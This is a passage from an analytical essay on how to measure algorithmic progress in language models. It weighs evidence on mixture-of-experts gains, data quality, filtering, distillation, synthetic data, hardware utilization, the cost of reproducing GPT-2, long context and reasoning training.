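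These are the largest estimates in the dispute and are probably too high. The largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters in total, so 10^25 is a very long extrapolation. The fitted irreducible loss is also 0.47, while most other studies of web text put it between about 1.7 and 2, which suggests the formula may not hold far outside the data.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, using separate rules to set the learning rate and batch size for each design. In the main comparisons, they held compute per token constant and varied the total number of experts, so the share of active experts ranged from 100 to 0.8 percent. A smaller share gave a lower loss at every compute budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the gain over a dense model increased with the budget. For a model with 3.1 percent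 of its experts active, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP.

They tested the prediction with a model of 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active on each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it had a slightly lower loss than a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, and used about a seventh of the compute. This is the best single piece of evidence for the higher figure, but the comparison doesn't quite meet a strict definition because both models trained on far more text than is optimal for their size.

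The gain from mixture of experts grows more slowly with compute than the transformer's gain does. Tian's coefficients imply that it rises by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the gain rises by about 15 percent a year, or about 9 percent using Krajewski's figures. If either study is right, Gundlach's series of models would show slow growth rather than none against dense transformers, though it would still show none if the baseline were the same mixture of experts.

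*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) gives results between the two positions. At budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, the best achievable loss fell steadily as the active share of the model shrank. A rough reading of its curves suggests a gain of about 3 when an eighth of the model is active and about 6 when a thirty-second is. These gains require training the sparser model on several times as many tokens per active parameter. Using the same ratio of tokens to active parameters for both designs therefore understates the gain from a mixture of experts, which may be one reason many comparisons found a gain of only about 2.

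Forethought uses the studies by Krajewski and Tian to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of past progress depended on scale. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 in their account of 2023 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88 to about 97 percent. But Tian's figure comes from a design with many small experts, only a few of them active, that became common after 2023. So a gain of about 2 may be a fair estimate for the models Ho and colleagues studied, and 7 a better one for the models of 2025.

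In theory, a mixture-of-experts design could change a scaling law's exponents or only its constants. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants, which would fit a fixed design giving a steady gain as compute grows. But developers have been adding experts as their budgets grow, and that can make the gain rise even if it is constant for each design. Whether each addition counts as a new method or a larger version of the old one is partly a matter of taste.

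All these gains are measured in FLOP, which favors sparse models because inactive parameters use none. On real hardware, inactive parameters still take up memory, and chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion parameters and found that, for a fixed number of FLOP, the best model was always the sparsest in their range, with 98.5 percent of its parameters inactive on each token.

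They then fixed the hardware instead, at four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. The best model was now a less sparse one, because the sparsest models kept the chips less busy and so completed less training. Its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's, a difference worth roughly 1.5 times the compute under the corrected Hoffmann law. Part of the measured gain from extreme sparsity therefore disappears when a developer counts chip time.

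### Testing on a ladder

Developers don't have the compute to try every idea at full scale, and a gain in a tiny model may not carry over to a larger one. They therefore often test each change at several sizes to see whether the gain grows, holds or shrinks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes this procedure in unusual detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active on each token.

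The company built a ladder of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all with the same ratio of tokens to active parameters. It then tested changes as follows:

1. Train the current recipe at each size and fit a scaling law, L = E + aC^(−α), to the results.
2. Train models with the proposed change and record the loss L and the compute C.
3. Use the scaling law to calculate how much compute the current recipe would need to reach the same loss, and divide by C.
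4. Accept the change if it reliably helps across the ladder, without making training unstable or lowering scores on other tests.

The third step gives

compute efficiency = (1/C) × (a/(L − E))^(1/α)

This is a compute-equivalent gain in which C is the new method's budget. With an exponent of 0.18, about what the corrected Hoffmann law implies, a 1 percent fall in reducible loss gives a compute efficiency of about 1.06. That gain would be only just detectable by Reflection AI, which couldn't distinguish differences in compute efficiency of less than 5 percent from random variation between runs. Reflection AI also found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. All of Gundlach's and Sanderson's models were well below that size, although the effect measured by comparing an LSTM with a transformer is much larger.

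From time to time, the company combined many accepted changes, trained the next larger model, and made the result the new baseline if it performed as the scaling law predicted. Testing the changes together accounts for overlap between their gains, which multiplying the separate gains would miss. Each new baseline also resets the measured gain to 1. A developer's internal record of progress is therefore a chain of small gains over recent baselines, which need not match a single gain measured against an LSTM.

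The ladder makes the final extrapolation much shorter. Because the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, compute grows with the square of the number of active parameters. Going from 6 billion to 23.4 billion active parameters therefore takes about 15 times as much compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate about 100,000-fold. Beam's final loss matched the prediction from the ladder.

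Researchers disagree about how much large-scale compute this kind of work needs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that developers with more compute have a large advantage because the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at scale. Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips.

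Beam's ladder gives each of them some support. Reflection AI chose its recipe using models trained with at most a fifteenth of the final compute, as Davidson would expect. But training a model with 6 billion active parameters at Beam's ratio of about 1,000 tokens per active parameter takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

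## Does better training data count as algorithmic progress?

Most of the controlled experiments so far compared old and new methods by training models on the same text, so they couldn't measure gains from better data. But developers have changed their training text a great deal since GPT-2, and this accounts for some of the rise in benchmark scores. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress that includes better data can therefore be much higher than one that leaves it out.

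Researchers can't measure the gain from better data by comparing training losses. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, points out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. One alternative is to let the training data vary but measure every model's loss on the same separate text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes tracking models this way, with published figures for the company's internal codebase. Training on new data that resembles the test text lowers this loss. GPT-2 and GPT-3, for example, do badly on the codebase partly because of what they trained on. Benchmark scores reflect the full gain from better data, plus an extra gain from data that resembles the benchmark questions.

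Nesov separates a source of data from the method that learns from it, while Epoch AI's "software progress" includes both. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) also separates them, by adding a number for data quality to the scaling law. A filter could reasonably count as an algorithm, since anyone can apply it to any collection of web pages. Thousands of answers written by paid experts are more like chips, an input that a developer buys.

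### The case that data did most of the work

Epoch AI credits AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. In 2025, Millidge argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data. If they use only compute and algorithms, they count every improvement in data as algorithmic progress.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. The dataset is larger and much closer to the tasks people test, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to coaching a child for an exam from birth. Llama 2 may well do better on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

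AI developers' spending also suggests that better data matters. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from large AI developers. Outsiders rarely see the effect of this spending, because nobody releases a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's.

None of this shows how much compute better data saves. A larger dataset takes more compute to train on, so the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 mixes the effect of better data with the effect of more compute. Millidge acknowledged relying more on experience than on detailed evidence.

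Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make the newer methods about a million times more efficient. The changes in network design look much too small to explain that gain. Better data could explain the rest, but the 10-fold rate could also be wrong. Epoch AI isn't convinced that better data is enough, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

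Millidge also proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new datasets, using the same compute, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier selected pages from a much larger web crawl.

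Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the number of parameters to find the best split between model size and data. All runs used the same tokenizer and passages of the same length. For most recipes they searched for a good learning rate, but for OLMo 2 they used the settings its developers recommended. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much less compute a newer combination needed to match an older one's score.

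| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | One standard error, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer methods | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The total for both comes from compounding the yearly rate of 1.57. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about methods to be larger than the table shows, because they could tune only a few settings.

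Even the combined rate is about half the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found. Patel and Han list several possible reasons, including the small scale of their runs, the benchmarks they used, and their decision to leave out better tokenizers, synthetic data and expert-written text.

### Fifteen, not forty-four

Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from methods and summarize the result as 3.24 times more gain from data. But gains in compute multiply, so a fair comparison uses their logarithms. The logarithm of 12.0 is 1.9 times that of 3.7, which makes data's share about two thirds.

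Data's share of "about two thirds" is based on a total gain of 44, the product of the two separate gains. The measured gain from combining them was about 15, well below 44 even allowing for the error bars. If each separate gain was measured from the 2019 starting point, then switching to the new data first gives a factor of 12, and the new methods multiply that by only 1.25. Switching methods first gives a factor of 3.7, and the new data multiplies that by about 4. Data's share of the measured total is 92 percent in the first order and 52 percent in the second, so "about two thirds" is a reasonable but imprecise summary.

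Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that the sum of a recipe score and a dataset score explained 88 percent of the variation in results. This shows that gains in benchmark points roughly add up, but not that compute gains multiply.

Even when two improvements' effects on a score add, the compute they save may not multiply. Suppose that at some budget new methods add 3 points to a score, new data adds 5, and both together add 8. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute adds 4 points with the old methods and data, 5 with either improvement alone, and 6 with both. The two improvements' effects are then additive, both on the score and on the gain from more compute. To find the compute saved, reduce the compute used with the improvements until the score falls to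 its old level. New methods save a factor of 10^(3/5), or about 4, and new data saves a factor of 10^(5/5), or 10. Together they save a factor of 10^(8/6), or about 22, rather than the 40 found by multiplying their separate savings.

The budget also matters because larger training runs need more data, regardless of its quality. With 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a network of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, enough for a budget of about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP without repeating data. Training Chinchilla on it would take about 155 passes through the whole dataset. At that scale, the newer datasets would give much better results, if only because they are larger.

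Small training runs can also understate a method's value. Patel and Han think many changes to the network helped mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, or by making them possible at all. An experiment with a few hundred million parameters measures almost none of that benefit.

### Data that resembles the test

The Pile, one of the newer datasets, did much worse than the 2019 dataset. It combines 22 sources, including patents, court opinions and medical papers, and little of this helps with easy questions in everyday English. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, also scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget. But it was better at predicting educational web pages, so using that as the measure would have reversed the result.

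The Apple study tested the effect of similarity directly. Its procedure had three steps:

1. Take the practice questions from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and measure how similar each document is to each question.
2. Train a simple classifier to recognize the documents that rank highest for at least one question.
3. Apply the classifier to the whole collection and keep the top 10 percent of the text.

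The Apple team estimated from more than 500 models, trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, that this selection gave a 4.7-fold gain in compute efficiency over the unselected text, with the network and optimizer unchanged. Against a strong existing filter, the gain was 1.8- to 2.5-fold. The gain also varied by benchmark. On one collection, gains over the unselected text ranged from 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, which tests understanding of pronouns, to 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A single estimate of the gain from better data could therefore fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on the benchmark used.

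Some of the improvement was limited to the targeted benchmarks. In a larger test, models trained on the selected text averaged 66.5 on the ten targeted benchmarks, while models trained on text from the existing filter averaged 64.8. On other benchmarks, the models trained on the selected text did worse, averaging 44.2 compared with 46.3. When the team instead targeted 39 varied benchmarks that excluded the original ten, the resulting models did about as well on those ten as models trained with the existing filter. Better selection can therefore help well beyond the targeted benchmarks, but scores on those benchmarks overstate the benefit.

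### Filters matter less as models grow

The Apple team also found that the best filter depends on compute. Keeping only the top 3 percent of the text worked best with less than 10^21 FLOP, the top 10 percent at around 10^22, and, by extrapolation, the top 30 percent beyond 10^23. They fitted this formula for the best percentage to keep:

F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

If the trend continued, F would reach 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used for Llama 3 405B. That is a long extrapolation, and the team warns that another formula might fit better at extreme scales. The shift was also much slower when they trained models of a fixed size on more and more text, which is closer to what developers do. The "100 percent" refers to a collection that its creators had already cleaned.

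In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether even basic cleaning is necessary. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, repeating the text as often as it helped, and measured loss on three sets of cleaner text. Models with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered text than with most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more did better with it than with any of the five after enough training.

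Mohri and colleagues found that low-quality text did surprisingly little harm to large models. When they added documents with the words in random order to the training data, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of this text than without it. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together. Using a simplified linear model, they also proved that a large enough network can learn unrelated tasks without interference, while a smaller one cannot learn them all. False statements would probably be more harmful than nonsense, but in a small check of web pages about benchmark questions, the researchers found far more pages supporting the right answer than contradicting it.

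By their estimate, developers still have reason to filter now. When they trained billion-parameter models, unfiltered text overtook conventionally filtered text after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens of their archive, they predict that unfiltered text would win at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The true threshold could be very different, because the extrapolation spans a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text and covers only dense transformers.

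These studies support Nesov's suspicion that a filter tuned on small models will be much less useful for large ones. If Nesov is right, the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured probably overstates the benefit of better selection alone at the frontier. A newer dataset could still have a larger advantage there because of its size.

### Better data or better use of it?

Hans Gundlach suspects that how developers use data matters more than its quality. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* starts from Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. OpenAI seems to have trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, in roughly ten passes through a smaller dataset. Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of selected educational web pages. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed fewer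 than 10 billion tokens, about a 10-fold reduction.

Much of this saving may come from avoiding OpenAI's inefficient use of its data, since OpenAI repeated the text many times and probably chose a poor ratio of tokens to parameters. Gundlach guesses that improving data quality without changing the amount gave only a 2- to 4-fold gain between 2019 and 2024. Counting better use of the data as well brings the gain to about 10-fold. Including that in the speedrun's progress would raise the total from about 30-fold to 300-fold over seven years, or from 1.6 to about 2.2 times a year. These figures are rough, since the estimate of how many passes OpenAI made through its data could be off by a factor of three.

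This does not easily explain Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data, because they chose a good ratio of tokens to parameters for every dataset and should have needed little repetition at their budgets. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. In one of the Apple team's comparisons, the existing filter left the HellaSwag score almost unchanged (60.4, against 60.5 for unfiltered text) but raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1. A comparison based on HellaSwag can therefore miss most of a filter's effect on factual questions. Gundlach acknowledges the limits of that test and finds the case for data stronger on specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

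### Who pays for the teacher?

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher," can make progress look especially fast. In the version that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied, the target for each prediction is the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of the actual next token, and the student minimizes

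−Σ p_teacher(a) × ln p_student(a)

where the sum runs over every possible next token a. The list gives the student more information than the text alone, because it also shows which other tokens would have been plausible. A developer without access to these probabilities can instead train on text that the teacher writes.

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of an older language model, BERT, and took only 3 percent of BERT's training compute. This looks like a gain of more than 30-fold. But somebody had to train BERT first. A fuller calculation is

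gain = C_old / (C_student + C_outputs + C_teacher/n)

C_old is the compute needed without distillation, C_outputs is the compute the teacher uses to produce the training targets, and n is the number of students that share the teacher. If C_old and C_teacher are both 1, C_student is 0.03 and C_outputs is 0, the gain with one student is 0.97, so distillation uses slightly more compute than training without it. With ten students, the gain is 7.7 for each. The gain approaches 33 only when so many students share the teacher that its compute per student is negligible.

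Generating the teacher's outputs also takes compute. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, producing its probabilities for each token takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on that token.

Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with up to 12.6 billion parameters and reached a similar conclusion. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training uses the compute better. Distillation works better when a teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to an amount of compute that depends on the student's size. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it.

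Estimates of catch-up progress usually count only the student's compute. This is appropriate for measuring how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model, since the teacher already exists, but not for measuring how much training methods have improved. MIRI's approach of tracking the model with the least training compute at each level of capability is especially likely to select distilled models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes similarly attributes the falling cost of running a model of a given capability mostly to distillation from ever better frontier models.

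Distillation seems to be common, though some developers avoid it. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, smaller companies can use it to multiply their effective compute several-fold, and Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers illicitly distilled its models. Microsoft AI (2026) did not use distillation for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, arguing that imitated abilities are faster to acquire but harder to steer.

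Patel sees the speed at which competitors catch up as evidence that data drives most progress. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, written before the experiment with Han, he notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. The short lag is suggestive, but training methods spread too. DeepSeek and Meta have described theirs in detail, and some labs may discover the same tricks independently.

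Distillation doesn't necessarily improve on the most capable models. If the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce much of its ability with less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer use another 10^25 FLOP to get a more capable model. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. Some of their student models did outperform their teachers, however, so the teacher doesn't always set the limit.

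### Text that models write

Synthetic data (training text written by models) can help even without a stronger teacher. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports results from more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. On larger datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on synthetic textbooks was worse. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the text beyond about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably improve results.

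Generating synthetic text can also take substantial compute. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP to write one token, nearly as much as it takes to train a 3-billion-parameter model on that token. This compute matters less if developers train several models on the same synthetic text, or train a much larger model on it.

Synthetic text could also, in principle, raise the frontier. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), models with 3 and 8 billion parameters got better at answering questions about a small collection of documents after training on rephrasings from a model of the same size. The rephrasings added no new facts, but they helped the models learn more from the documents they had. However, in *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's gains from its own synthetic text began to level off, and text from a 70-billion-parameter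 model also stopped helping much by 700 million tokens.

Training on model-generated data is more promising where a computer can check the answers. A developer can have a model attempt many mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. This data is better than the model's average output, so the next model can learn to outperform the one that produced it. Calling this "data progress" seems odd, because the improvement comes from the procedure that generates and checks the text.

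### How much text is left to select from

Curation, by contrast, draws on a finite supply of text. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from Common Crawl. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet. One heavily filtered dataset keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a 240-trillion-token crawl. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Repeating the filtered text helps less after about four passes, which provide only about 15 trillion tokens.

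Training that model would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok 4. With 100 times as much compute, the best dense model would need ten times as much text, or 200 trillion tokens. Training on each page four times would reduce this to 50 trillion different tokens, about a fifth of the crawl, so a filter could discard at most four fifths of the text, compared with the 99 percent it discards now. Developers who train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter could discard even less.

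Developers can therefore gain only once from switching from pages that Reddit users liked to the best pages on the whole web, just as they can gain only once from correcting the ratio of tokens to parameters. To keep gaining from data at the rate Patel and Han measured, about 1.5 times a year, they would increasingly need new text, written by experts or generated by models.

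## Do hardware tuning, long context and reasoning training count?

A forecaster who has decided how to treat data still has to decide about engineering that keeps chips busy, methods that let models read long texts, and training that teaches models to reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that well-known estimates of fast progress mix these things together. He sorts improvements into five categories:

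| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture of experts, new optimizers | Under 10-fold since 2018 |
| Long context | Attention that uses less memory | Very important, no number |
| Hardware tuning | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code | 3- to 20-fold on a fixed setup, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, distillation | Important, no general number |
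| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Can't be expressed as efficiency |

The first row excludes the transformer and the correction to compute-optimal training. Byrnes calculates its figure by multiplying 3 for mixture of experts, at most 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. The product is 9, or about 1.3 times a year over eight years.

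The last factor is a guess, and the first version of his post had put the whole row at 3 to 5. He raised that estimate after a commenter listed 15 methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and credited the Muon optimizer alone with a gain of about 2. Carefully tuned comparisons mostly put Muon at 1.1 to 1.4, which weakens the objection. One of the paper's authors also replied that many of these methods came after the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023.

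### Amodei's fourfold rate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a much higher number in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), where he guesses that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. He calls an improvement that halves the cost of reaching a given capability a twofold "compute multiplier," and says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. He also cites a rate of 1.68 times a year from work his team published in 2020, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

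Fourfold progress every year for seven years would be a 16,000-fold gain. Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold since 2018 and finds even that unbelievable. Several commenters replied that Amodei was only describing the present rate. If the rate was 1.68 times a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the total would be about 330-fold. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up so much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020, but there are also far more researchers now.

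Even 330 is more than 30 times Byrnes's total for the core learning method. Much of the remaining gap may come from what Amodei counts. His examples include running a model more efficiently on its chips, and he says new generations of hardware have the same effect. He also says the 1.68 leaves out "efficiency and hardware," which suggests that the 4 includes them, though the wording is unclear. He uses the rate to judge whether DeepSeek-V3's training cost in dollars was normal. If the 4 includes chips that give 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, everything else contributes a factor of about 3 a year.

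### Counting the same work twice

Byrnes suspects that some of the rest is double counting. In his example, a company's training runs use 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, a share called utilization. The company then buys more chips, and utilization drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster spends more time moving data between chips. Engineers write better code and bring it back to 60 percent, which looks like a 1.5-fold improvement in software.

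Suppose the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000, and its engineers kept utilization at 60 percent when it would otherwise have fallen to 40 percent. Its training compute doubled, from the equivalent of 6,000 fully used chips to 12,000. A forecaster who measures compute by the operations performed has already counted the engineers' work in that doubling, so multiplying by another 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase in effective compute. The forecaster could consistently count a 1.33-fold increase from the chips (6,000 to 8,000) and a 1.5-fold increase from the engineers, but hardly anyone outside the company could separate the two.

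The same thing can happen with lower-precision arithmetic. A new chip may be fast only if the numbers in the network use fewer bits, and engineers have to change the training method to make that work. If this lowers the cost by a factor of 1.3, the saving may be counted both in the new chip's performance per dollar and in the company's list of algorithmic improvements.

The available evidence suggests that tuning has contributed little to the long-run rate. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes, the standard measure of utilization counts only the operations the training calculation requires, and excludes the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. The commenter who listed the untested methods also collected utilization figures: 30 percent for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, 55 percent for ByteDance's MegaScale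 system in 2024, and 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and the improvement from 2019 to 2025 averages about 4 percent a year.

Wizwand's *Training Efficiency on Large Language Model Pre-training* lists 21.3 percent utilization for GPT-3, which widens the range to about 2.6-fold. But these runs used very different numbers of chips, and keeping 32,000 chips 39 percent busy may be a greater achievement than keeping one chip 30 percent busy. Byrnes accepts this and thinks engineers have to keep improving their code just to hold utilization steady. Their work matters a great deal to developers because it makes larger runs possible, but it belongs under growth in compute.

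### GPT-2 for $73

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how much the accounting matters. According to Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the model in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. By January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat program could beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

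Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down. Adding his factors one at a time gives these rates:

| What the rate includes | Factor added | Total | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method only | 5 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Plus better data | 8 | 40 | 1.7 |
| Plus hardware tuning | 2.5 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Plus cheaper hardware | 6 | 600 | 2.5 |

Byrnes chose the factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so the match is not evidence for them, but some can be checked. The TPUs had a peak speed of 420 teraflop/s each, and an H100 has about 989 for ordinary 16-bit training. At the prices Karpathy used, a dollar of rental buys 6.3 times as much peak computation as in 2019, close to Byrnes's factor of 6.

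That leaves a factor of about 94 for everything else, compared with Byrnes's 100. If OpenAI trained GPT-2's 1.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, the run took about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the new run, which is 24 times less. The remaining factor of 4 comes from utilization, which rose from about 12 percent to 46 percent. But if OpenAI made three times as many passes through its data, the reduction in FLOP was 72-fold and utilization improved only 1.3-fold. The division between better methods and better-used chips therefore depends mostly on how many passes OpenAI made, which it never published.

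Hans Gundlach has broken down the cost of Karpathy's earlier replication of GPT-2, from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* puts the rental cost of the eight chips at $28 an hour. Gundlach starts from $50,000, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOP, and gets about $1,670. The actual cost of $672 was about 2.5 times lower, which he attributes to better utilization and other gains that don't reduce FLOP.

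His factor of 10 is probably too high. It is based on a peak speed of 1,979 teraflop/s for Nvidia's H100, which the chip reaches in 16-bit arithmetic only when half the numbers in certain matrices are zero. With the ordinary peak of 989 teraflop/s, hardware accounts for a factor of about 5.5 and the gap grows to 4.5. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could each be off by a factor of four, so the gap could be negligible or quite large.

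Comparing the two replications raises a doubt about Byrnes's split between methods and data. The 2024 run used roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about seven times as much as nanochat in January 2026, and both trained on the same kind of filtered educational web pages. If the two runs reached the same ability, the learning method improved about sevenfold in under two years, more than the fivefold improvement Byrnes allows for all seven years. However, the two runs were tested differently, and the earlier one only had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

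Better data also helped. In March 2026, nanochat's contributors switched to a newer dataset, which cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of about 1.4. Training now costs around $48.

### Long context

A transformer stores a set of numbers for each token so that it can relate later tokens to earlier ones. In the original design, each attention head (one of many units that do this in parallel) has its own set, and a long document can fill the chip's memory. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shares one set among all the heads in a layer, which cuts this memory 64-fold for a layer with 64 heads.

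Multi-query attention makes the model slightly worse on short passages. Later variants recovered most of the loss, but a compute-equivalent gain measured at a fixed, short length still shows no benefit from it. In the small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, it even wasted compute, so including those results would lower the estimated yearly rate. But without multi-query attention, a model might be unusable for a task that requires reading a whole book.

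Training on long passages also takes a lot of compute, and developers have found ways to do less of it. DeepSeek trained a model mostly on passages of about 4,000 tokens, then used a technique called YaRN to extend its context to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 more training steps. Byrnes thinks the whole category is probably very important but knows of no good measurement of it. He is skeptical that it could contribute a factor of more than 100 toward Amodei's rate, but he doesn't rule it out.

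### A tenfold gain from reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model to go through reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from this training as a multiple of pretraining compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of earlier GPT models, uses the curve to estimate the pretraining compute needed to match o1's score, and divides that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

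On a set of graduate-level science questions, the result was about 9. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates on science and mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute. The curves are based on few models, and outsiders can't be sure that both models in each pair share the same pretrained model.

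Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have worked hardest.

A one-time tenfold gain from reasoning training can produce very different yearly rates, depending on how many years it is averaged over. If pretraining improves threefold a year, the combined rate is 4.4 times a year when the gain is averaged over six years, 9.5 over two years and 30 over one.

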